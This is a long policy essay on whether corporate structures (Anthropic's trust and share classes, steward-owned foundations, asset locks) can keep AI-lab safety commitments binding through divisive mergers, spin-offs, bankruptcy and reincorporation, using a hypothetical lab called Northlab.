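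*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot stop a model release. If they dislike one, they can advise against it or replace directors, but the new directors would still have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests.

Much depends on the trustees using their power to appoint directors. In early October 2026, one of the trust's board seats had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Although the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could generally break a tie.

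The charter that loops examined did contain a useful protection against moving the work elsewhere. Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could not veto the transfer, but it could ask its directors to oppose it before it happened.

### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, says that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The paper calls the arrangement a "modest experiment".

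The exact threshold was hard to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-generated check of the charter terms, reports that the general threshold rose to 85% in November 2024, while a 75% threshold applied to the founders' voting stock. According to loops, by September 2026 the charter had no provision for shareholders to override the trust; loops presumed that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

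This secrecy supported the argument in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If stockholders can rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent, an outsider needs to know how many shares that takes and who holds them. An 85% threshold protects the trust well if hundreds of unrelated investors hold the stock, but much less well if five friendly investors do.

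Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing changed who holds the votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked shareholders in September to give its seven co-founders collective voting control. A company owned by the founders now holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote. Ordinary Class A shares, including those the public bought, carry the other 49.9%. Employees other than the co-founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters.

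According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under these terms. If so, outside investors can no longer undo the arrangement. This helps if the danger is a shareholder revolt over lost profits, but not if the founders themselves want to be free of the trustees.

The founders would have something to gain. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price of $83, the sums are:

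240 million × $83 ≈ $19.9 billion per founder

20% of $19.9 billion ≈ $4.0 billion left after the pledge

The pledge reduces the founders' financial interest, but $4 billion is still a lot of money to have at stake in a release decision. The founders could also give away nearly all their stock and still keep their 50.1% voting share.

Class F disappears once the company has had fewer than three of its seven founders for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date. After the founders leave, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four members in October were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist.

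Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see investors' power to overrule trustees as a strength. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) warns about "self-appointed" guardians who can sacrifice investors' profits. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the investors' override made Anthropic's arrangement workable because trustees who feared removal would back down before a fight began.

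Fried was describing the arrangement before the listing, but the main weakness of an override for safety purposes is still the one in Fried's argument, that trustees may back down without anyone casting a vote. A drafter who wants some protection against reckless trustees could let a court or an outside panel remove them for misconduct. Trustees would still be free to make an expensive safety decision in good faith.

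### A veto share held by an outside foundation

Steward ownership keeps control with people or bodies bound to a purpose and prevents them from selling that control for private profit. The Purpose Foundation, which promotes the idea in Europe, offers one of the simpler versions. It divides a company's rights among different shares:

- People active in the business hold about 99% of the votes but have no claim on profits through those shares.
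- Investors can hold shares with a claim on profits but no ordinary votes.
- The Purpose Foundation holds the last 1% of the votes, with a veto over selling the company or removing the steward-ownership rules.

Ecosia, a search engine that spends its profits on climate projects, adopted this model in 2018. Its managers still run it, and the foundation does not vote on products or budgets. To accept a takeover offer, the managers would need consent from the foundation, which would receive nothing from the sale.

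Northlab could give a foundation a similar share with a veto over any change to the trustees' powers. The foundation would need little money and no expertise in running a lab. But a veto covers only the actions listed in the charter. If it lists only a "sale" of Northlab, the founder could license its latest model to Newlab without asking anyone.

The foundation also needs protection. Its board could be captured, or the foundation could run short of money or come to depend on fees from the companies it polices. Northlab's charter could name a replacement in advance and bar anyone with a financial interest in the lab from the foundation's board.

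### Foundations that own companies

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that owns or controls an operating business. Denmark has more than a thousand, including those that control the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The founder permanently gives the shares to the foundation. It has no owners, so nobody can buy it, and its board must follow its charter.

The board cannot change that charter without approval from a public authority, usually the Danish Business Authority. Its officials receive no dividend if the foundation sells the company, which makes them better gatekeepers than shareholders. But they can still agree to a change for other reasons, such as growth or jobs.

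Forbidding a foundation to sell its shares in a company does not stop the company from selling shares in its subsidiaries. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns the German optics company Zeiss and the German glassmaker Schott outright, and its statute forbids it to sell the shares of either. But both companies have listed subsidiaries, Carl Zeiss Meditec and Schott Pharma.

A charitable foundation holds about 94% of the capital of Bosch, the engineering group, but has no votes. A separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93% of the votes and almost no capital, and its members have little to gain personally from selling Bosch. But they include current and former Bosch executives and choose their own successors, so they may be slow to challenge management.

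Bosch's foundation ownership worked as its designer intended, but regulators still had to police the company's products. In 2019, German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million over its role in the diesel scandal, for failing to supervise the supply of engine-control software that carmakers used to cheat emissions tests.

In 2022, Patagonia, a US clothing company then worth about $3 billion, adopted a similar split. The family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, transferred all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes.

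Because family members and close advisers oversee the trust, outsiders have to rely on them to turn down a sale. Denmark's requirement for official approval gives outsiders more protection. A founder can create a strong lock quickly while one family owns everything, as Patagonia's did. A lab with a dozen investors would have to persuade or compensate each of them.

### Whether foundation-owned companies last

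Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of the research on Danish foundations. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) used Danish company records to compare foundation-owned businesses with others. It found that foundations changed their holdings less often than other owners, and that foundation-owned companies replaced managers less often and borrowed less.

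Supporters of steward ownership usually quote the survival result. About 60% of the foundation-owned companies survived for 40 years, compared with about 10% of the others. If the risk had been constant, this would mean losing roughly 1.3% of foundation-owned companies and 5.6% of the others each year.

Thomsen's earlier work was on profits. A 1996 study compared foundation-owned companies with family-owned and widely held ones among Denmark's 300 largest, using accounts from 1982 to 1992. The foundation-owned companies performed about as well as the others. A 2004 study with Caspar Rose found a similar result for companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange. Economists had expected worse, because a foundation has no owner who gets richer when the company does.

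None of these studies assigned companies to foundations at random. A founder usually creates a foundation after the business has succeeded, so a foundation may acquire a company that was already likely to last. The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose every company has the same 5.6% yearly risk of disappearing, whoever owns it, and founders donate their companies at age 25. The chance of an ordinary new company reaching 40 is 10%. For a donated company, which has only 15 years left to survive, it is:

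0.944¹⁵ ≈ 42%

In this example, the donated companies are four times as likely to reach 40 even though foundation ownership has no effect on survival. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry, but they cannot fully adjust for a founder's skill, a valuable patent or a family that would have refused to sell anyway. Danish tax and company law may also explain part of the result.

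For someone drafting a safety commitment, the finding about stable ownership is more useful than the one about survival because it suggests that foundations seldom sell their companies. The studies did not measure whether the companies kept promises that cost them money.

### What an asset lock protects

An asset lock is a legal rule that keeps an organization's assets committed to its purpose, even on sale or closure. The UK's community interest company, or CIC, has an unusually clear one. Parliament created the form in 2004 for businesses that serve a community. Tens of thousands now exist, most of them small.

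A CIC can trade and have shareholders, but private shareholders may receive no more than 35% of its distributable profits in total. It must sell assets at full market value unless the buyer also has an asset lock. If it closes, anything left after it pays its debts and returns shareholders' capital goes to another asset-locked body. It can become a charity, but not an ordinary company.

The CIC regulator reviews annual reports, investigates complaints and can remove directors. It intervenes sparingly, an approach better suited to a small community business than to a company training frontier models.

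The full-value rule also leaves a large gap for AI. If Northlab were a CIC, it could sell its best model's weights to Newlab for a fair price of $10 billion. Northlab would have to keep the $10 billion for its community purpose, but Newlab could release the model without safeguards. An asset lock preserves the value of what a company owns but doesn't control what people do with it, as a safety commitment must.

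US state officials applied a similar principle when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. They often required an insurer with charitable obligations to transfer its value to a new foundation, as Blue Cross of California did. Two later cases show why the approving official's interests matter.

In Maryland, the insurer CareFirst proposed to convert and sell itself to WellPoint for about $1.4 billion. The state's insurance commissioner rejected the deal in 2003, partly because of the large payments it promised to executives. In New York, the legislature allowed Empire Blue Cross to convert in 2002 and directed 95% of the proceeds to the state, largely to pay for health workers' raises, and only 5% to a foundation. Consumer groups sued, but the state's highest court upheld the law in 2005.

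A drafter should avoid giving the money from a conversion to the body that has to approve it. New York's legislature approved a conversion when it faced a budget shortfall, while Maryland's commissioner, who did not need the sale money, refused one. The money from converting an AI lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be a much larger temptation.

### Where locks came under strain

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the sale agreement created an independent board to protect the company's social mission. The board's members chose their own successors. In 2021, the board announced that it would end sales through its Israeli licensee, over Unilever's objections. Unilever overrode the board the next year by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls.

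Fried and Reiter conclude that the board's action backfired. They also emphasize the cost to Unilever, whose market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. The board's decision probably explains only part of the drop, since investors also disliked Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business that winter.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, attributes the problem to ownership, because a mission-driven subsidiary with a single shareholder has no other investors who could defend the mission. The independent board could sue under its contract, but Unilever controlled the money, appointed the chief executive and could sell the business.

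Unilever separated its ice cream business in December 2025, and Ben & Jerry's went to the new Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within weeks, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit for independent directors, which made the long-serving chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board ineligible. Term limits are normal good practice, but an owner that sets the eligibility rules for its own overseers can use them to remove particular overseers. Anthropic's trustees at least decide their own term lengths.

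The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own a majority of the brewer's shares. This limited how much new stock Carlsberg could issue, since the foundation would have to buy half of it. In 2007, the authorities approved a looser rule that let the foundation's share of the capital fall as low as 25% if it kept a majority of the votes. The next year, Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner from shareholders to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

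The change kept the foundation in control and removed only a restriction on capital. It shows that Danish approval is a real but not permanent check, and that the pressure to amend a lock may come from a business opportunity rather than bad faith.

A charitable trust for a school in Pennsylvania controlled about 77% of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company. In July 2002, the trustees decided to sell the company so that the school would not depend on one stock. Wrigley offered $12.5 billion. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community and won a temporary order against the sale. The trustees then voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale, and Pennsylvania changed its law to make a future one harder.

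Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used Hershey's share price to estimate what blocking the sale cost investors. The price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. They estimated that shareholders lost about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million lost by the trust that funds the school.

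The case shows the risk of relying on trustees' financial disinterest. The trustees stood to gain nothing personally and still had a respectable reason to sell. If the founder, Milton Hershey, wanted the trust to keep the company regardless of price, he needed to forbid a sale in the trust deed.

### Whether a lock starves a company of capital

Investors pay less for shares if someone else can sacrifice their profits, and an AI lab needs a lot of money. Fried argues that guardians also slow decisions, because management has to win over one more group. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI and started their own AI companies, did not adopt such a structure.

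Anthropic's listing is strong evidence against the broadest form of this objection. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale to seven technology companies, even though a trust elects most of its board. The private buyers received Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary stock but no general vote. Amazon and Google hold stakes of 14.6% and 13.4% on the same terms.

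Investors have long accepted limited voting power in companies they want to own. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Companies with this structure that listed since 1980 have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That comparison is weak evidence about safety locks, because most multi-class structures protect founders who want the company to make money.

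Anthropic's case has a similar limit. Investors bought in during an AI boom and may have cared little about the trust because the founders and employees can overrule it. A lab with weaker sales and a trust that nobody could overrule might have raised much less. Bosch and Zeiss largely avoid this problem by financing growth from profits, but a young lab may have to pay for its computers years before they generate any revenue.

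Taking away investors' votes does not remove all their influence. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and several of its shareholders are also suppliers. These suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used those rights to put pressure on the company. But Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion within a year, which gives it a reason to release products on schedule no matter who elects its directors.

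A lab can separate voting rights from capital most easily before it needs the money. Carlsberg had to ask for a looser rule when its foundation's majority stake became an obstacle to growth. Northlab could authorize nonvoting shares in its first charter and state that no investment, loan or supply contract may give an outsider a say over its safeguards.

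## Testing whether a duty survives a split or spin-off

A restriction on a company's ownership applies only to that company. Northlab could keep its trustees, charter and safety framework unchanged and move its models, staff and computers to a second company with none of those safeguards.

US manufacturers facing tens of thousands of injury claims have separated their liabilities from their assets in much the same way, so there is plenty of evidence about what courts can do. But most of those liabilities were debts, unlike a promise to test or withhold a model.

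### How Texas lets one company become two

Texas law treats a divisive merger as a kind of merger, even though it splits a company instead of combining two. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business Organizations Code*, it works like this:

1. The company writes a plan of merger that names every company that will exist afterward and includes a charter for each new one.
2. The plan allocates the company's property and each of its obligations among the resulting companies.
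3. The owners approve the plan. In a Texas corporation, this normally takes two-thirds of the shares.
4. The company files a certificate with the state. When the split takes effect, each asset belongs to the company named in the plan, without "any transfer or assignment having occurred".

A new company then has only the obligations that the plan assigns to it, unless the plan, another law or a contract provides otherwise. If the original company survives, it keeps all the obligations it had before. If the plan leaves out an obligation, all the resulting companies are bound by it.

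If a contract forbids a company to transfer or assign something, the company can use the "no transfer" wording to argue that it has done neither. UTCLE's *Texas Twists in M&A*, a set of legal training slides, cites *TXO v. M.D. Mark*, in which a Texas appeals court read the wording literally. TXO had merged into its parent, and the court found that the merger had not transferred TXO's licensed seismic data. In *PPG v. Guardian* (1979), a federal appeals court took the opposite approach to patent licenses, holding that they did not pass in a merger without the patent owner's consent. A court could apply either approach to a license for model weights.

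Delaware has had a similar procedure for limited liability companies (LLCs) since August 2018 and for limited partnerships since August 2019, but not for corporations. Four of the LLC rules in the Delaware Code matter to someone drafting a safety commitment:

- The plan can allocate "duties" as well as debts.
- The company's founding agreement can forbid division altogether. If it has no rule on divisions or mergers, owners entitled to more than half the profits can approve one.
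- The plan can rewrite the surviving company's agreement despite any restriction on amendments, unless the restriction expressly covers amendments made through a division or merger. A trustees' veto over "any amendment" might therefore fail.
- In contracts signed before August 2018, a ban on mergers or asset transfers also applies to divisions. Newer contracts don't get this protection, so they should mention divisions by name.

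### The Texas two-step

In a Texas two-step, a company splits in two through a divisive merger, then puts the half with the liabilities into bankruptcy. The Fourth Circuit's ruling in *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026) describes how CertainTeed did this.

CertainTeed, a maker of building products, spent about $2 billion on more than 300,000 asbestos lawsuits between 2002 and 2019 and still faced about 60,000 claims. In late 2019, it split into two new companies and ceased to exist. One, DBMP, received all the asbestos liabilities, $25 million in cash and a siding and trim business worth about $150 million. The other kept the CertainTeed name and received everything else.

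DBMP filed for bankruptcy in early 2020, which automatically stopped the asbestos lawsuits against it. The bankruptcy court also barred asbestos claims against the new CertainTeed, which had not filed for bankruptcy.

CertainTeed had been spending $100 million to $110 million a year on claims and lawyers. At that rate, DBMP's own assets would have lasted less than two years:

$175 million ÷ $105 million ≈ 1.7 years

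The claimants therefore depend on a funding agreement in which the new CertainTeed promised to pay DBMP's asbestos liabilities and bankruptcy costs without a cap.

Other large companies have used the same two steps.

| Original business | Company given the liabilities | Split and bankruptcy | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia-Pacific | Bestwall | July and November 2017 | About 64,000 pending asbestos claims |
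| CertainTeed | DBMP | Late 2019 and early 2020 | About 60,000 pending asbestos claims |
| Two units of Trane Technologies | Aldrich Pump and Murray Boiler | May and June 2020 | $545 million trust proposed in 2021 |
| Johnson & Johnson's consumer unit | LTL Management | October 2021 | About 38,000 pending ovarian cancer claims |

### Johnson & Johnson's three attempts

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) faced claims that its talc baby powder had caused cancer. On 12 October 2021, its consumer unit split under Texas law into a new consumer company and LTL Management, which took the talc liabilities. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later. J&J and the new consumer company promised to fund LTL up to the value of the consumer business, about $61.5 billion.

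The first attempt failed because of that promise. In January 2023, the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, ordered the lower court to dismiss the case because LTL had access to so much money that it was not in financial distress.

LTL filed for bankruptcy again in April 2023, about two hours after the first case formally ended. It had replaced the original funding agreement with a weaker one. Outside bankruptcy, J&J no longer backed LTL, which left only a company worth about $30 billion to do so. LTL also offered claimants $8.9 billion. In July, a judge dismissed the second case for the same reason the first was dismissed.

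In September 2024, J&J tried again in Houston with another new company, Red River Talc, and a settlement worth about $9 billion. Judge Christopher Lopez rejected it on 31 March 2025. He found serious defects in the vote meant to show claimants' support, and said the plan released too many other companies from liability. J&J went back to fighting the claims in ordinary courts.

The second attempt is the most useful for a drafter. J&J controlled both sides of the funding agreement, so it could replace the agreement when its terms became inconvenient. A company that promises to support another company's obligations should not be able to end that promise without the consent of someone outside the corporate group.

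### Whether a solvent company can use bankruptcy

The Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, has been much more favorable to these companies. Bestwall, DBMP and Aldrich Pump all filed there. In February 2026, the court refused to let two sets of asbestos claimants continue their lawsuits against DBMP.

In the Fourth Circuit, anyone who claims that a bankruptcy is in bad faith must show both that the company had an improper purpose and that the reorganization is futile. A rich company can usually defeat the futility claim because it has the money to complete a plan. Judge Robert King, in a dissent, called his court a "safe haven" for wealthy companies, according to *Over Dissent Again, Fourth Circuit Allows Mass Tort Reorgs Without Financial Distress* (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2026).

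The majority said it was not deciding whether the two-step itself was legal. But Ralph Brubaker, a law professor who also advises lawyers in one of these cases, told ABI that the ruling created a clear conflict with the Third Circuit. In April, the full Fourth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Law360's *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step* reported that by November, critics were again asking the Supreme Court to take up the two-step.

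The companies' main defense is that bankruptcy pays claimants faster and more fairly. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so many future claimants do not yet know they are ill. In 1994, Congress created a bankruptcy procedure for asbestos claims that puts current and future claims into one trust and treats them alike. The Fourth Circuit noted that this procedure does not require a company to be insolvent, and that all of the old CertainTeed's assets remained available to claimants.

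The fairness argument has some force, because a trust would have spread the money more evenly. In 2018, a Missouri jury awarded 22 talc plaintiffs $4.69 billion, later reduced to about $2.1 billion, while other people with similar claims against J&J got nothing.

These cases have moved slowly. DBMP has been in bankruptcy for more than six years, and Peter Bergrud, whose family wanted to sue it, died before it filed for bankruptcy. Bestwall's case is nearly nine years old. According to Law360's *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11*, Bestwall's chief legal officer denied that the company would abandon the case but admitted that it was exploring more bankruptcy filings. In a new appeal, Bestwall is accused of having filed in bad faith, according to Mealey's *Executor In Georgia-Pacific Debtor’s Case Tells 4th Circuit Stay Relief Warranted* (2026).

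The companies can reply that claimants' lawyers caused much of the delay by fighting the bankruptcy process. The bankruptcy judge in DBMP's case thought the process could be faster than the state courts if both sides cooperated. But claimants who never agreed to a bankruptcy have little reason to cooperate.

### Whether a promise can replace the assets

Fraudulent transfer law lets creditors recover property, or its value, after a debtor has moved it out of reach. They can win by proving that the debtor intended to "hinder, delay or defraud" them. They can also win without proving intent if the debtor received too little in return and could not pay its debts afterward.

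Fraudulent transfer law can still apply to a split that is called "no transfer". Delaware's statute expressly makes all the resulting companies liable if a court finds that the plan was a fraudulent transfer. Creditors can then collect from more companies, but the division remains valid and the old company is not restored.

The dispute in DBMP's case is about what the funding agreement was worth. Neifeld reports in *Critical Texas Two-Step Valuation Question in DBMP Fraudulent Transfer Suit Under Advisement* that the claimants' lawyers called it an "IOU". They relied on a rule that an "unperformed promise to furnish support" does not count as value. Lawyers for CertainTeed and its parent, Saint-Gobain, answered that the rule was about personal care, such as a promise to look after a sick grandmother, and that the agreement was an enforceable contract without a cap.

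Judge Ashley Austin Edwards decided that a funding agreement can count as value, but called for a trial on whether the split was a fraudulent transfer, according to ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*.

Robert Lawless, another law professor quoted by ABI, asked why the split should matter if the group could pay as much before it as after. He suggested that a promise to pay differs from payment. The difference is small if the promise is enforceable and the company making it stays rich, but it could be large over the decades in which asbestos claims will keep arriving.

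### Kerr-McGee and DuPont

In a conventional spin-off, a parent company moves a business into a subsidiary and gives the subsidiary's shares to the parent's shareholders. The subsidiary becomes independent, and the parent can transfer old liabilities to it.

Kerr-McGee, an oil and chemicals company, spun off its chemicals business as Tronox in 2006. Tronox took on the liability for decades of pollution from businesses that Kerr-McGee had mostly closed, while Kerr-McGee kept the valuable oil and gas fields. Anadarko, another oil company, bought Kerr-McGee a few months later for about $16 billion. Tronox went bankrupt in January 2009.

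In December 2013, a judge found that Kerr-McGee had intended to hinder and delay its creditors, and put the damages between $5.15 billion and $14.17 billion. Anadarko settled for $5.15 billion in 2014, and about $4.4 billion of that went to environmental cleanup and claims. This is the best precedent for making the company with the assets pay, but the money arrived almost nine years after the spin-off.

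When DuPont spun off Chemours in July 2015, it transferred to the new company much of its liability for PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used to make products such as Teflon. Chemours also borrowed heavily and paid DuPont a dividend of about $3.9 billion.

In 2019, Chemours sued its former parent, alleging that DuPont had badly underestimated the liabilities. DuPont had estimated its maximum exposure in one group of cases at $128 million, but those cases settled for $671 million. The court sent the dispute to arbitration because the separation agreement required it, even though DuPont had written that agreement while it still controlled Chemours.

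In January 2021, DuPont, Chemours and Corteva, another company that came out of DuPont, agreed to share up to $4 billion of PFAS costs. Unlike DBMP, Chemours had independent shareholders and directors with a reason to challenge the terms. If Northlab's founder controls both companies after a split, neither is likely to sue the other.

### When a buyer inherits an obligation

Successor liability can make the company that takes over a business answer for the old company's obligations. It is an exception to the rule that a buyer of assets does not take on the seller's debts, as *Asset Sales Under Texas Law* (2023) explains. Courts in many states make the exception in these situations:

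- The buyer agreed to take on the obligation.
- The deal was a merger in all but name.
- The new company is a mere continuation of the old one.
- The parties used the sale to defraud creditors.

Texas is much stricter about when a buyer takes on a seller's obligations. Counsel Stack's *Texas § 10.254* (2026) reproduces a statute under which a sale of assets is not a merger "for any purpose". The buyer generally owes only the obligations it expressly assumed, unless another statute provides otherwise.

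US labor law is a closer comparison to a safety commitment because it can impose on a successor a duty to act. In *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), Burns, a security company, had taken over a contract to guard an aircraft plant. It employed 42 guards there, 27 of whom had worked for the previous contractor. The Supreme Court held that Burns had to bargain with the guards' union but did not have to follow the labor contract the union had negotiated with its predecessor.

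By analogy, a law could require a company that takes over most of an AI lab's staff to deal with the lab's trustees. The law would also have to separately require the company to keep the lab's safety promises. Otherwise, the company could meet the trustees every month and reject everything they asked for.

### Why a safety promise usually has no creditor

Fraudulent transfer law protects creditors, meaning people with a right to payment, even an uncertain or future one. But Northlab's promise to test a model before releasing it doesn't entitle anyone to money, and the people the model might harm may never have dealt with Northlab.

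A funding agreement doesn't solve this problem either. The new CertainTeed can pay DBMP's debts because claimants can use money from any source. But money doesn't enable company B to test or withhold a model that belongs to company A. B would need A to promise to follow B's framework and to give B's trustees access to the model.

The appropriate remedy for a safety promise is a court order requiring or forbidding an action. Courts find it easier to enforce a promise not to release a particular model than a promise to run an adequate testing program, which they might have to supervise for years. They also need to act early, because an order can't recover weights that people have already downloaded.

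A duty that nobody can convert into a right to payment may survive bankruptcy, which generally cancels or reduces claims for money. In 1993, the Third Circuit held that Torwico Electronics still had to clean up hazardous waste at a site it had left years earlier, because the state was trying to end a continuing danger rather than collect a debt. A regulator could make a similar argument about a dangerous model if it already had legal power over the model.

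Northlab could also create a creditor deliberately. Suppose it signs a contract to pay an independent foundation $2 billion if any company releases one of its High models without the listed safeguards. If there is a 20% chance of such a release after the split, the expected cost is:

20% × $2 billion = $400 million

If company B takes this obligation and only $50 million in assets, it is arguably insolvent from the start, and the foundation could sue under fraudulent transfer law. The contract would have to justify the $2 billion as a reasonable estimate of loss, because courts refuse to enforce penalties. The foundation would win money, but the model could stay on the market, so the clause works mainly by making the split expensive.

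### Splitting Northlab

Suppose Northlab is a Texas corporation. Its plan of merger puts the staff, the computers and the weights of its new High model into company A. Company B keeps the safety framework, the charter with the trustees' veto, a separate agreement with the trustees and a few old models. The founder has 55% of the votes and the early investor has 15%, which together are enough to reach the usual two-thirds.

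Company B now has no High model, so it can keep its promise not to deploy one without safeguards, but Company A never made that promise.

| Who might object | Ground | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Breach of the charter or of their agreement | A halt before the split; afterward, mostly orders against B |
| Shareholders who voted no | Right to be bought out, where the law gives one | Cash for their shares |
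| Lenders and injured users | Fraudulent transfer | Payment from A |
| State attorney general | Charity law, if a charity owns Northlab, or consumer deception | A halt, or corrected public statements |
| Members of the public | Usually none | Usually nothing |

The trustees have the strongest reason to object but a weak legal argument, because their veto covers changes to the promise and the plan doesn't change it. They would have a stronger case if the charter required their approval for any merger, division or transfer of a High model. OpenAI's nonprofit has some protection of this kind, because its approval rights cover changes made "by way of merger or otherwise".

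Lenders have an easier case if B cannot pay them, but A can end the case by paying, and lenders have no reason to insist on safety tests in a settlement. They may also be satisfied from the start if the plan allocates their loans to A, so a founder who wants a quiet split would do that.

The filing deadline also helps the company, because creditors often have only about four years to bring a fraudulent transfer case. A model might not cause serious harm until after that. A user injured in the fifth year could find that company B has no money and that it is too late to challenge the split.

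### If the duty is a policy, a contract or a license condition

If the framework is only a published policy, A can usually ignore it. The main exception is deception. If A keeps the Northlab name and website, users may reasonably believe that the framework still covers A's models, and a consumer protection agency could act against A. But A could resolve the problem by clearly stating that the framework belongs to another company.

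California's SB 53 might not fill the gap. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and A could argue that it has only received one. That argument weakens once A fine-tunes the model. But even if A then has to publish a framework, it can leave out the promise, as Newlab could.

A contract with the trustees gives them a right to sue, but the plan can still allocate that contract to B. Texas's statute allows a contract to provide otherwise, so a clause binding every company that results from a split would let the trustees argue that A is bound. A safer method is to require A to sign the contract before the split can take effect.

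The choice of law matters if the contract has no such clause. Delaware courts read a duty of good faith into every contract. They apply it sparingly, but it might prevent Northlab from emptying the company that made the promise. Texas courts generally don't recognize this duty in ordinary business contracts. Trustees who rely on the spirit of their agreement would have a better chance under Delaware law.

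A license condition is the most likely to survive, if the law forbids anyone to run the model without a license. Company A would then need its own license, and the regulator could refuse it or attach the old condition. Under US nuclear law, for example, nobody can transfer a reactor license, directly or through a change of control, without written consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility Exelon needed that consent before it spun off its nuclear plants as Constellation Energy in 2022.

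The United States has no comparable license for frontier models. A private license could serve part of the same purpose. For example, an independent foundation could own Northlab's weights and license them on condition that the safeguards are in place. The foundation could refuse to license A. But the license should state that a merger or division counts as a transfer, because a Texas court might otherwise follow *TXO* and find that nothing had been transferred.

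## Judging a move to another jurisdiction

Northlab can use the Texas split only if it is a Texas company. If it is a Delaware corporation with offices in San Francisco, it can become one by winning a shareholder vote and filing papers, without moving any staff or computers out of California.

News reports say that a company is "leaving" a state when it does this, moves its head office or takes a product off the market, although the three have different legal effects.

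| Move | Duties that can change | Duties that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the state of incorporation | Directors' duties; shareholders' rights to vote, sue and see records | Contracts, debts, licenses and AI laws |
| Moving headquarters or staff | Employment law, including whistleblower protection; AI laws that depend on where people build or use a model | Company law, contracts and AI laws tied to customers |
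| Training or releasing a model elsewhere | AI laws that depend on where the company trains, uses or sells the model | Company law, contracts and duties for models still on the old market |

### What the state of incorporation controls

Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company's directors, officers and shareholders, wherever those people live. When the travel website Tripadvisor planned to move its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada, a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, wrote that "the only independent variable is the law governing its internal affairs" (quoted in *Has Professor Solomon Rebutted Vice Chancellor Laster's Theory Of Damages*). Customers, employees, lenders and regulators rely on other laws, which reincorporation does not change.

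Shareholders can sometimes use company law to enforce safety. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. Boeing had its headquarters in Chicago, but Delaware law applied because Boeing was a Delaware corporation. The shareholders built their case on board records that Delaware law had let them inspect. In 2021 the court let the case proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

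The same suit would be harder to bring in Nevada. Directors there are liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, and shareholders have little access to company records even when they suspect wrongdoing, according to Weinstein, Richter and Epstein in *Delaware Supreme Court Overturns Tripadvisor Decision, Providing a Clearer Path for Reincorporation*. Delaware also requires proof of bad faith in oversight cases, so losing access to records may matter more than the difference in the liability standard.

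A move can also remove a lock in the charter, because the company adopts a new charter written for the new state. Under Delaware's majority rule, Northlab's founder could approve this kind of conversion alone. The trustees' separate contract with Northlab is safer, because the law chosen in a contract still governs it after the company reincorporates.

### Leaving Delaware for Nevada or Texas

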